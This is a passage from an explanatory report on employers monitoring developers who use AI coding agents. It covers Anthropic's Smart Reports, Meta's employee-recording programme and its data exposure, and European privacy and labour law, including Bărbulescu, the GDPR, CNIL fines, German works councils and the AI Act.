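Almost none of this requires developers' names. An administrator can connect the ticket system, loosen a rule or write a shared skill without knowing who had the trouble. Names help when a team wants to ask a colleague how they did something well, but the team could ask for volunteers. Anthropic also sells a gentler method. Its *Create surveys for your organization* describes short questions that appear inside Claude, with the answers combined for administrators. Developers decide what to reveal in a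 survey, but they can't report an obstacle they haven't noticed, and they rarely know what a session cost.

### The press reaction

Critics focused on what managers could do with the reports, whatever Anthropic intended. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, argued that the feature gives management direct oversight of how efficient employees seem when they use AI. He also connected it to Anthropic's need to win corporate customers before its stock market listing. His point about incentives is fair, because the employer, not the developer, pays for the product, so a feature that employers like and developers dislike can still sell well.

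Wilkins doubted that hiding names would work, because others had used common language models to identify people in an earlier set of supposedly anonymous data from Anthropic. That data came from interviews, so the case does not prove that Smart Reports have the same weakness. But an employer has one advantage over an outsider in identifying people, because it could give a model the team's task list, calendar and code history along with the session summaries.

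Some coverage overstated what managers can see. The headline of InternetUA's Ukrainian article, *Claude показуватиме керівникам, коли працівники відволікаються від роботи* (2026), translates as "Claude will show managers when employees get distracted from work", but the article explains that personal sessions appear only in totals. A manager of 40 people would learn that the team had 60 personal sessions, but not who had them. A manager of only two people would learn much more about each of them from such a total.

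### AI use in performance reviews

Employers were considering AI use in personnel decisions before Smart Reports existed. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, published a memo telling staff that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. In an email that reached the press that summer, Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer division, told managers to consider employees' use of AI when assessing them. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had fired engineers who, without good reason, had not started using the company's AI coding tools by his deadline.

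These employers were mainly interested in whether people used AI at all. Shopify used a questionnaire, which needs no session data. More seriously, former Meta employees allege that the company tracked token use and relied on it in choosing whom to lay off. The allegation comes from *Anthropic 推出 Claude 智慧報告 監控員工 AI 使用引發倫理爭議* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that gives neither their names nor their evidence.

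The evidence that managers use AI to measure the work itself is firmer. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), three of the company's economists interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude. As Heil recounts, one operations supervisor began each day with an AI report on the output and error rate of every member of a 12-person team that extracted data from documents. If someone had slowed down during a particular hour, the supervisor would ask them what had happened. At another firm, an agent scored customer service conversations on dozens of measures for a dashboard that managers watched. The scores came from a two-year-old model, and the managers did not take them seriously.

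Neither team consisted of developers, and the monitoring the researchers heard about did not always involve Claude. But a Smart Report with names revealed would give a manager of developers much of the information that supervisor had, though not every morning. Whether a manager may act on such a report depends partly on local law. Some jurisdictions restrict automated discipline, and in some European countries elected employee representatives can refuse a monitoring tool.

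### How people respond to measurement

Employers might accept the loss of privacy if monitoring made people work better, but the general evidence for that is poor. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. It did find that monitoring increased stress, and that workers' attitudes were better where employers monitored openly and less intrusively. The samples cover many kinds of work, so the results may not hold for developers who use agents.

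People also adapt to whatever their employer counts. People Managing People's *Coaching and Surveillance Come in the Same Tool* describes factory workers who reset Frederick Taylor's stopwatch when he left the room, and remote workers who jiggle a mouse to look busy. Usage figures for agents are at least as easy to inflate. A developer can raise a token count by running a pointless task overnight, or a line count by asking for longer code.

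This may make more work for colleagues. *Working with AI* describes "Claude grenades", in which heavy users pass long AI-generated material to others who have to make sense of it. One user sent the IT team seven pages of instructions. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article about the study on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, links the problem to companies that encourage "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. The link is plausible, but interviews can't establish that the targets caused the behaviour.

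An engineering executive in the study, whom Heil quotes, said that employees used to make their work clear to their manager and now want to make it "legible to the agents" their manager uses. For a developer, that could encourage useful habits, such as writing clear requests and finishing one task per session. It could also mean asking embarrassing questions somewhere else. Heil often hears "Can my boss see this?" in workshops on Microsoft's Copilot, and suspects that people who are unsure of the answer choose safer prompts and try fewer things, though he admits he can't know what participants are thinking.

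One executive in the study discovered that employees would not tell him how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. According to 虎嗅网, 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% directly helped employees and only 1% gave them more rest. Two-thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI. The employees' caution is understandable, since anyone who reveals a faster method may get more work or show that the team needs fewer people.

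Smart Reports pick out the sessions that saved the most time and the repeated work that others could copy, which is what these employees were hiding. Finding these methods would benefit the employer and colleagues who still do the task the slow way. The person who worked out the method would lose the ten hours unless the employer agreed to share them.

The interviews can't show how common this behaviour is, because the sample was small and not random, all the companies were Anthropic's customers, and the researchers did not compare monitored teams with unmonitored ones. If it is common, it also creates a security problem, because a developer who wants to keep a shortcut private can move the work to a personal account, which neither the report nor the security monitor covers.

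## Meta's recording of employees' computer use to train AI

In April 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began recording how its US employees used their computers so that it could train AI agents to do similar work. The recording covered developers' coding software and the company's internal AI tools. It was not meant to find leaks or block harmful actions, so it shows what can happen when an employer openly records its staff for a purpose other than security.

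### What Meta recorded and why

Meta told staff about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) in a memo on 21 April. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional snapshots of the screen. HRKatha's *Andrew Bosworth to employees* (2026) lists email, chat, coding software and internal AI systems among the approved platforms. Meta installed the software only on US employees' computers, because European law would probably have prohibited it.

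Meta said its models struggled with ordinary computer use, such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using keyboard shortcuts, and needed real examples to learn from. It could have paid contractors to produce them, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told a company meeting that models learn from watching smart people and that Meta's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire.

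Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, promised that the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance. He also said that safeguards protected sensitive content, but did not specify which content. Employees asked Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, for more detail, and Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes some of his replies. He wrote that the project had completed a privacy review, and that Gmail was an approved application, so anyone with concerns might do best not to check personal email at work. When an employee asked about opting out, he replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop."

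Employees learned in May that the tool drew on more than 200 apps and websites, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), a Reuters story. It also captured any email or direct message that a US employee received, wherever the sender was, including messages from colleagues in Europe, who were outside the programme. Meta said it had notified these colleagues, and that it was interested in how people interact with computers, not in what was on their screens. That may well be its aim, but logging the keystrokes in an email also records the email's text.

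One employee used Anthropic's Claude to analyse the tool's log files, and others repeated the analysis. She concluded that Meta had added MCI to the data security software already on its laptops. By her account, this gave the tool access to code changes, copied text, web addresses and the times when a computer slept and woke, and the tool stored this data without encryption. Another Meta spokesperson, Dave Arnold, called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not discuss the specific claims.

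If she was right, Meta collected training data with software it had installed for security. This would be a form of function creep in which the software itself is repurposed, before any data exists to misuse. An employer that already monitors every coding agent could do the same without installing a new program that its developers might notice.

### The petition and the pause button

In early May, Meta employees began circulating *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, which asked the company to stop collecting computer-use data for AI training altogether. They complained that nobody had shown them a completed privacy review, and that some executives could opt out when they could not. They predicted that the tool would inevitably pick up social security numbers and health information, and that the collection could lead to a breach. As a precedent, they cited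 the €91 million fine that the Irish data protection regulator imposed on Meta in 2024 for storing users' passwords in plain text.

*Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that on 12 May employees posted flyers in at least five US offices, some calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". The petition had more than 1,500 signatures by 3 June and eventually more than 1,800. That is about 2% of Meta's roughly 80,000 employees, but a larger share of the US employees it was recording. It is hard to infer how the others felt, because many signers gave their full names and job titles when Meta was about to lay off a tenth of its staff.

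Meta made its first concessions six weeks after the announcement. Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) relays a report about an internal memo, in which Meta promised stronger privacy protections and let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time. Some could also request an exemption. According to AIChief's *Meta Curbs Employee Tracking & AI Tool*, these were people who handled sensitive content, worked remotely or were worried about bandwidth. The tool sent so much data that some employees used up a month's home internet allowance within days. The campaigners replied that Meta should scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever".

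### The exposure and the suspension

On Monday 22 June a Meta engineer reported that anyone in the company could open data that the programme had collected. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes the internal notice, which listed 45,000 tables in a data warehouse. They contained "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data". The number of tables doesn't show how many people the data described. *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026) reports that Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 0 is the most severe.

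That day, Meta announced it was pausing the programme. It said it had designed the programme carefully, with privacy safeguards, and had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. An employee who was furious about the exposure also saw no evidence of malicious access. But this was only the first day of the investigation, and Bosworth wrote that Meta still had to "track down every data access and understand it".

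Bosworth had earlier assured employees that the data was "tightly controlled", with the same access controls as other sensitive data. He now acknowledged that the programme had not met the standards in its own privacy review, because Meta had set the access permissions wrongly. The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* describes an interview filmed later in June, in which he added that a researcher working with the data had put a transformed version of it in the wrong place. He stressed that there had been no outside intrusion and that Meta did not suspect foul play.

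The programme has apparently not resumed. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (15 September 2026), Meta described it as suspended rather than cancelled and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta had not said how it had used the recordings or whether it had trained any models on them.

### How the recordings became a risk

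An employee commenting on the incident wrote that they and "many thousands" of other staff had opened personal tax and medical information on their work computers. Bosworth had warned people about personal email in April, but it is hard to keep all private business off a laptop used all day, and employees can't keep performance reviews off it at all.

A tax form, a performance review and a private chat are normally in separate systems, each with its own access rules. A recording of someone's screen and keystrokes can copy material from all of them into one place. A single mistake with permissions can then expose all of that material, even if the original systems remain secure.

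Bosworth's account of the researcher points to a further weakness: researchers who train models have to filter and convert their data, and each new version needs its own permissions. Bosworth called the data "quite secure" and said that very few people had access, but that may have been true only where Meta first stored it. Employers that copy agent transcripts into a legal archive or an outside vendor's product face the same problem for as long as they keep the copies.

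A security monitor also stores data that could be exposed, but it may prevent other leaks. Meta's programme offered employees and customers no such protection, so for them the exposure had only a downside. In Meta's favour, an employee found the fault and reported it through the company's incident system, and Meta began shutting down the recording the same day. A company with a weaker reporting culture might have left the tables open for much longer.

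### What the promise about purpose covered

None of the reports suggests that Meta broke its promise not to use the recordings for performance assessment. The performance data in the exposed tables is not evidence that it did, because a manager who wrote a review on a recorded laptop would have unintentionally added such data to the recordings.

Meta's promise about how it would use the data didn't control what a curious colleague might do if they found the data tables accessible. A team lead who read someone's private conversations there could remember them at that person's next performance review, whatever the company's policy. Employees therefore needed working access controls as much as they needed the promise.

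The promise also did not apply to Meta's other data. Futurism reported in May that Meta counted AI use in performance reviews. Meta could have kept its promise about MCI and still used figures from another system to judge the same people by how they used AI.

Many employees were more worried about the stated purpose of the recordings. Bosworth wrote that Meta was working towards a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct, review and help to improve them. An engineer might reasonably conclude that the recordings would help to automate their own job. Meta's promise offered no protection against that, because training agents was the stated purpose. A promise to use recordings only for their stated purpose is meant to prevent function creep, but it doesn't help employees if that purpose is against their interests.

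This is relevant to coding agents because their transcripts would be good training material. Bosworth wanted agents to learn from the moments when people felt the need to intervene. A developer who rejects an agent's edit and explains why produces such an example, and an employer that keeps transcripts for security already has it on file. The reports do not show Meta reusing security transcripts for training. But an employer could do so without a new recording programme, since it would need only permission to use the old records. Meta announced its recording, but these developers might never learn that the use of their transcripts had changed.

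Employees can also rely on a promise about purpose only as far as they can check it. Meta told employees that it had "dissociated" the recordings from information identifying them, so it could not look up or delete one person's data. This would make it harder to rank people by name, but it would also prevent employees from finding out what Meta had recorded about them. The separation can't have been complete in practice if the tables contained private conversations, because people often identify themselves by what they write.

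### Whether a pause is a real choice

The 30-minute pause was better than nothing. WIRED gives the example of an employee scheduling a personal appointment, for which a pause works well. It works less well when the employee can't predict what will appear on the screen. The following cases are invented:

| Situation on a recorded laptop | Would the pause keep it private? |
|---|---|
| A developer books a medical appointment | Yes, if the developer remembers to pause first |
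| A colleague in London sends the developer an unexpected message about an illness | Probably not, and the colleague has no button to press |
| A coding agent displays a production password from a settings file | Probably not, because the developer didn't know the agent would open the file |
| A manager spends eight hours on confidential personnel files | Only with 16 pauses in a row, or an exemption |

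An employee who forgot to pause the recording could not fix the mistake later, because Meta said it could not delete an individual's data. Letting employees erase the last half hour would have covered the second and third cases, which pausing mostly does not.

Exemptions lasted longer, but employees had to ask for them and Meta decided who got one. In *'We have heard your concerns'*, Hale (2026) doubted that Meta would grant every request. Asking could also feel risky during a round of layoffs, even if Meta never held a request against anyone.

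Bosworth later described a much wider choice, saying that Meta had expanded the opt-outs a couple of weeks after the launch and that employees had an "infinite pause" they could use whenever they liked. This conflicts with reports of the June memo, according to which the pauses came six weeks after the announcement and lasted at most half an hour each. He may have meant that people could keep renewing the pause, or Meta may have loosened the rule again before the suspension. Employees who must press a button every half hour to avoid being recorded have less choice than those who are recorded only if they agree.

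Bosworth also gave a technical reason for the wider opt-outs, saying that a model learns more from varied examples than from many similar ones. If so, Meta gained little by recording nearly everybody, and volunteers from a range of jobs might have worked almost as well. Volunteers could differ from other employees in ways that matter for training, but Meta could have tested that before making the programme compulsory.

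Letting people pause security monitoring is harder to justify. When an employee pauses recording for AI training, the employer loses half an hour of examples, but if a developer can pause a security monitor, so can an intruder using the developer's account, and perhaps the agent itself. An employer therefore has a good reason not to let developers pause the log of an agent's commands. That reason is much weaker for the text of the developer's prompts, and it doesn't apply to reusing the log for training. An employer could keep the security log compulsory and still ask each developer's permission before training on it.

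### What the protest achieved

Six weeks of protest led to a short pause in the recording and a right to request an exemption. After the data exposure, Meta stopped recording within a day, or as soon as it could turn the recording off on every laptop. On the face of it, the exposure achieved far more than the 1,800 signatures.

However, the two are difficult to separate. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reports that the pause followed many critical comments on internal forums and shocked some staff. The petitioners had predicted a breach in writing, so Meta could hardly call the exposure unforeseeable. Employees had also passed memos and screenshots to reporters throughout, which made it harder for the company to deal with the fault quietly.

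Later events also suggest that the protest mattered. Meta marked the incident as closed on the day of the report, which probably means that it had corrected the permissions. If the permissions had been the only problem, Meta could have restarted the programme within weeks. But the programme was still suspended in late August, and Meta was indicating that any new version would be optional. Making it optional wasn't necessary to correct the permissions, but it would address one of the employees' main complaints, that they had no choice. Meta may have had other reasons, including Bosworth's doubts about repetitive data and the prospect of a dispute with European regulators.

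Meta still did not give employees the commitment they had asked for, never to collect such data for training. It can restart the programme when it chooses, and its statement that participation would be optional is another assurance that staff have no obvious way to enforce. Staff had no vote on the programme before it began, and their petition could not bind the company, though it could embarrass it.

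## European law: notice, proportionality and works councils

European law requires employers to tell employees about monitoring in advance and to keep it proportionate, meaning no more extensive than its purpose requires. The law probably deterred Meta from recording its staff in Europe. In Germany, elected employee representatives can also delay monitoring until the employer negotiates its terms. Most existing decisions concern chat messages, screenshots and cameras, so applying them to coding agents involves some guesswork.

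### Bărbulescu v. Romania

The leading judgment on employers who read their employees' messages is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence in 46 countries.

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company's rules banned personal use of its equipment but did not mention monitoring. In July 2007 the company circulated a notice about a colleague it had dismissed, partly for private use of the internet and the phone. In the notice, it warned that it would monitor and punish misconduct. Bărbulescu signed the notice sometime between 3 and 13 July. From 5 to 13 July the company recorded his messages as he sent them.

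On 13 July the company showed him charts of his internet use and asked for an explanation. He replied that he had used Messenger only for work. Fifty minutes later the company produced 45 pages of his messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him on 1 August.

The Romanian courts upheld Bărbulescu's dismissal. One reasoned that the company could check his claim only by reading the messages. A smaller panel in Strasbourg found no violation of his rights, but in 2017 the Grand Chamber disagreed by 11 votes to 6. The judges held that "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero", so he kept some right to privacy despite the ban on personal use. The Romanian courts had failed to protect that right because they never established whether he knew about the monitoring beforehand, why the company needed it, or whether a less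 intrusive method would have worked.

The Grand Chamber listed six factors for national courts to consider:

1. **Notice.** The employer should normally tell employees about the monitoring before it starts, and be clear about what it involves.
2. **Extent.** Reading the content of messages is more intrusive than recording when and to whom someone writes. Courts should also consider how much the employer monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results.
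3. **Reasons.** The employer needs a legitimate reason, and a weightier one if it reads content.
4. **Alternatives.** Courts should ask whether the employer could have achieved its aim without reading everything.
5. **Consequences.** These include what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for the purpose it had declared.
6. **Safeguards.** In particular, the employer should not be able to read content unless it has warned the employee of that possibility.

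The employee must also be able to have a court review the monitoring.

The judgment did less for employees than its best-known sentence suggests. Bărbulescu received €1,365 for his costs and nothing for the loss of his job. Chatzinikolaou (2017), a doctoral student in law at Ghent University, welcomed the result but warned that whether employees could relax depended on the court's grounds. The court mostly faulted the Romanian courts for not asking the right questions, so an employer with good answers to those questions may still read its employees' messages.

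### The six factors applied to a coding session

In the payment-test session, the developer asked the agent about a medical appointment and colleagues' pay. Bărbulescu's messages went to other people, so a court might not count questions typed to software as correspondence. It would very probably still treat the medical question as part of the developer's private life, because the Strasbourg court has extended the same protection to records of a person's internet use.

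| Factor | A monitor that logs the agent's commands | A monitor that stores full transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The employer explains beforehand that it logs commands under the developer's name. | It also explains that colleagues may read prompts word for word, and which colleagues. |
| Extent | The log shows that the agent opened the password file. It shows only the time and length of the personal questions. | The transcript contains both questions and the answers. |
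| Reasons | An agent can leak a password or delete files in any session. | The same reason applies to the coding work, but hardly to the appointment. |
| Alternatives | A rule against opening the file would store less, but somebody has to foresee the danger. | The employer could rely on the command log and open a transcript only after an alert. |
| Consequences | Mild if the security team just replaces the password. Serious if a manager uses the log to judge the developer's pace. | Potentially serious, since a manager could learn about an illness or a grievance over pay. |
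| Safeguards | Access for the security team only, and a short retention period. | The same, plus a stated reason for each transcript opened and a record of who opened it. |

The command log would probably pass if the employer gave proper notice. One of the Romanian courts had defended the monitoring as a way to protect the company's computers and trade secrets. The Grand Chamber called these risks theoretical, because nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to them. An employer that monitors agents has a better argument, since even a careful developer's agent can publish a screenshot or read the wrong file, and such incidents have happened. But this argument justifies collecting only the data that helps prevent or investigate such incidents. The employer would need another reason to collect active time and rejected edits, which Claude Code's default telemetry also includes.

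Transcripts are harder to justify. An employer's best argument is that prompts can clear a developer of blame, as in the case of the deleted shared folder. That supports keeping prompts for a while and opening them after an incident, but gives little support to managers reading them routinely or to keeping every session for years. Bărbulescu's employer recorded nine days of messages, while a company using Anthropic's six-year default would hold a record more than 200 times as long.

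The notice also has to be specific. Bărbulescu's employer had announced that it would monitor misconduct, but not that it might read his messages. An employment contract clause about "monitoring company systems" would have the same defect if the employer then started collecting transcripts of developers' agent sessions.

### What the GDPR requires of employers

Bărbulescu needed ten years to establish that the courts should have protected him. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, imposes duties on employers from the start. It covers both monitors in the table, because a log of an agent's commands under a developer's email address is the developer's personal data.

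An employer needs a legal basis to process such data. Consent is a weak basis, though it seems the fairest, because it is valid only if freely given, and an employee who worries about their job can hardly refuse. Developers can also withdraw consent at any time, and a security monitor that stopped whenever one did would offer little protection.

Most private employers therefore rely on legitimate interest. They have to identify a genuine interest, show that the monitoring is necessary for it, and weigh that interest against those of the people they monitor. Network security counts as a genuine interest, so the first step is easy. The other two depend on whether a less intrusive method would work and how far the monitoring intrudes, which are much the same questions as in Bărbulescu.

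Health information needs a further justification from a separate list, which does not include legitimate interest. No item on that list clearly covers an employer that stores prompts, including a developer's question about a medical appointment. The employer can argue that it never wanted the information, but this is less convincing once it knows that its transcripts contain such questions and keeps them anyway.

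Purpose limitation is the rule most relevant to function creep. An employer must specify its purposes when it collects the data and cannot later use the data for an incompatible one. A company that told its developers it logged commands to detect leaks would have trouble defending the use of the same log in a performance review. It could declare both purposes at the start, but it would have to justify each, and measuring output is a weaker reason for close monitoring than preventing a leak.

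The employer may also keep data only as long as the purpose requires. The mere possibility that a session might matter one day is unlikely to justify keeping every session for six years.

If monitoring is likely to create a high risk for the people it affects, the employer has to assess its impact before starting. European regulators regard systematic monitoring of employees as a typical case. The assessment describes the monitoring, why it is necessary, what could go wrong and how the employer will reduce the risk. Where appropriate, the employer must ask employees or their representatives for their views, though it does not have to follow them. It generally does not have to publish the assessment either, so European developers could have the same complaint as the Meta petitioners, who said nobody had shown them a completed privacy review.

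For an individual developer, the right of access may be the most useful part of the GDPR. An employer must provide a copy of the personal data it holds about someone who requests it, normally within a month. A developer whom the security team blames for 4,000 deleted files could use this right to get the log and the transcript. The employer can remove parts that would harm other people, such as a colleague's messages, and it can't provide a session it has already deleted.

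### The French fine

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, applied these rules to workplace software on 19 December 2024, when it fined a real estate company €40,000. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the CNIL inspected the company after complaints in 2022. It found two cameras that continuously recorded sound and pictures in work and rest areas, and monitoring software on remote employees' computers.

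Privacy Laws & Business' *France* identifies the software as Time Doctor, a commercial time-tracking product. The software counted employees as inactive if they did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes, and the company could deduct unexplained inactivity from their pay. The law firm Hogan Lovells adds that the software took regular screenshots and measured the time employees spent on websites the company had classified as productive or unproductive.

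Most of the CNIL's objections apply to some way of monitoring coding agents:

| What the company did | The CNIL's objection | Closest equivalent with coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Measured inactivity by keyboard and mouse | Someone in a meeting or on the phone is also working. | Judging developers by their active time |
| Took regular screenshots | This amounted to almost permanent surveillance and collected too much. | Storing every transcript |
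| Told employees about the software orally | The company could not show that it had told them everything. | Switching on prompt logging after a brief mention in a meeting |
| Let several people share an administrator account | This was poor security for sensitive data. | Letting several analysts share a key to the transcripts |
| Made no impact assessment | Monitoring this intrusive requires one. | Turning on content logging because the setting is there |

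Measuring keyboard inactivity would work even worse for developers who use coding agents than for the company's own staff. A developer who gives an agent a long task and then reads through its changes may work hard for half an hour without typing.

The company argued in its defence that the measures had lasted only 11 weeks and that it had informed employees orally, according to HR Policy Global's *GDPR*. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the CNIL found the software had been in use for longer, from September 2021 to October 2022. The CNIL did not name the company because it was small, but publicised the case so that other employees would know about such monitoring.

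Looking for leaks is easier to defend than measuring productivity, which is what this company was doing, but a security purpose does not excuse everything. CNIL's *Hidden cameras* (2025) describes a €100,000 fine for the Paris department store La Samaritaine, which had responded to a rise in storeroom thefts by installing cameras that looked like smoke detectors and could record sound. Employees discovered them within weeks. The thefts were a much more concrete problem than anything Bărbulescu had done, but the CNIL still penalised the store for concealing the cameras.

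The law firm Freshfields describes an earlier CNIL decision about Amazon's French warehouses. The CNIL objected to managers having 31 days of detailed productivity figures for each worker, it reports, because weekly totals per person would have been enough to assess workers and plan their work. Amazon disputed the decision, so it is better evidence of the regulator's thinking than of settled law. By the CNIL's reasoning, an employer that wanted only to plan training would have trouble defending its use of the daily figures Anthropic provides on each developer's commits and rejected edits.

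A fine of €40,000 is small next to the cost of a serious leak, although the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlawful monitoring can also leave an employer unable to use the evidence it collects. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court reviewed the dismissal of a web developer whose employer had installed a program that recorded every keystroke and took screenshots. The court refused to consider the recordings because the employer had installed the program without a specific suspicion.

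### Codetermination in Germany

Regulators and courts usually become involved after the monitoring has begun. A German works council, which employees elect to represent them, can intervene earlier through codetermination, its right to agree to or refuse certain measures. Employees can elect a council in any business with at least five permanent staff, but fewer than half of private-sector employees have one.

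Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council this right over the introduction and use of technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed" to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A command log with developers' names therefore qualifies even if the security team never looks at anyone's output.

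If the two sides cannot agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision replaces the missing agreement. The council cannot block a monitor forever, but it can make the employer negotiate, and a court can order the employer to stop using a monitor introduced without agreement. The usual result is a written works agreement, which can specify what the monitor records, who may read it and when the employer deletes it, and can forbid using the data in performance reviews. Such a ban would turn Anthropic's instruction not to evaluate individuals with Smart Reports into a rule that the works council could enforce.

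A works agreement cannot legalise excessive monitoring. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that such agreements must fully comply with the GDPR.

### The Hamburg decision on ChatGPT

On 16 January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court decided one of the first German cases about AI and works councils. A global manufacturer of medical technology had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools and had put guidelines on its intranet. Use was voluntary, and employees who wanted the tools had to open private accounts, at their own expense according to the lawyers Fingerle and Schubert (2024). The works council had not agreed to this and asked for an injunction ordering the company to withdraw the guidelines and ban the tools.

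The court refused. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the court saw no risk of surveillance because employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a browser. OpenAI might record what they typed, but the employer could not use those records to monitor them because it had no access to their private accounts. The browser also kept a history, but the company already had an agreement with employee representatives about browsers.

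A monitored coding agent differs from the Hamburg case in nearly every respect that mattered to the decision. The employer requires developers to use a company account, installs settings they cannot change, and can read the commands or even the transcripts. The monitor is meant to give the employer the access that the Hamburg employer lacked. So the decision, which a court of first instance made in urgent proceedings, gives an employer almost no help in introducing such a monitor without the works council.

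Some employers also accept this. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from an association of textile employers, treats the Hamburg ruling as an exception and advises that section 87(1) no. 6 covers any AI system that could even theoretically monitor performance or behaviour.

In a later ruling, from July 2024, the Federal Labour Court likewise held that headsets letting supervisors listen to conversations among shop staff required codetermination, even though nobody recorded the conversations. A dashboard that displayed developers' prompts live and stored nothing would presumably require it too. A rule that only stops the agent from opening a password file, and reports nothing to anyone, gives the employer no information about the developer, so an employer that relied on such rules might not need the council's agreement under this provision.

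In another case, the regional labour court in Cologne held that a conciliation board dealing with an AI-related restructuring cannot also decide on the introduction and use of the AI systems if one side objects (Albrecht, 2026, *Klare Grenzen für die Schlichtung bei KI- und Digitalisierungs-Umbau im Betrieb*). The works council still seems to have its right over monitoring, but it may have to pursue that right separately. None of these rulings concerned a coding agent, so monitoring one remains untested in court.

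The Hamburg decision also gives employers that want to avoid negotiations a reason to tell developers to use private accounts, which the employer cannot monitor. The employer would then have no record if an agent leaked a password, and company code would go to a provider under terms that only the developer had accepted. Developers would keep their privacy from the employer but lose evidence that might clear them. A company account with a negotiated limit on who reads the logs would probably be better for both sides.

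### When the AI Act applies

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if its intended purpose is to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, to decide on promotion or dismissal, or to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits. The intended purpose is mainly the one the provider states in its instructions and marketing.

Many monitors for coding agents probably fall outside this definition. A DLP rule that searches for 16-digit numbers is not an AI system. The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode is an AI system, but it checks whether the agent's next action is safe, not how well the developer works. A system that rated each developer's prompting skill for a performance review would clearly be high-risk. OpenAI's triage agent is harder to classify, because it looks for misbehaving agents but may report that an engineer approved something they shouldn't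 have.

An employer can also turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. If an employer ignored Anthropic's instruction and used Smart Reports to evaluate individuals, the Act could treat the employer as the provider, which few managers who reveal a name in a report are likely to know. The employer would then have to take on the provider's much heavier duties, such as risk management and technical documentation.

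Before using a high-risk AI system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that this duty does not cover other AI systems. Because the duty is only to inform, it gives workers less influence than a German works council already has.

The employer must also assign a competent person to oversee the system, and must keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. These logs record how the monitoring system operated, so the rule does not require the employer to keep every developer's transcript. The logs could help a developer show that the system had misjudged a session.

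The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, which Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *The Future of Quality Jobs and Workplace AI* describes as an attempt to simplify the rules on AI and data. The Omnibus proposed postponing the duties for workplace systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Employers can check the current text of the Act for the date that applies. The GDPR and national codetermination rules apply in the meantime.

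### The Quality Jobs Act

The EU already has stricter rules on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or judge work, but they apply only to people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Employed software developers therefore lack some of the protections these workers have. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the rules. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), platform workers gain the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review important decisions and to contest those decisions.

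The Commission plans to address this gap in a Quality Jobs Act. It published a roadmap on 4 December 2025 and consulted unions and employers twice, with the second round ending on 28 September 2026. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* lists algorithmic management and AI as one of the five areas in the second consultation. The Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several laws.

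Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible, hoped to have the proposal for a Quality Jobs Act adopted in early December 2026. It had apparently not appeared by 5 December, when the summary on the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* page covered the platform rules and a consultation on telework but no such proposal. Even after a proposal, developers would have a long wait. The platform rules took five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws.

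Unions want binding legislation. The European Trade Union Confederation argued in the Bărbulescu case that employers should have to inform staff representatives, and it repeated the demand in its reply to the first consultation, ETUC (2026). In Demokraatti's Finnish article *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) ("My boss is an algorithm"), Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Finnish unions' office in Brussels, fears that the political climate will weaken the new rules.

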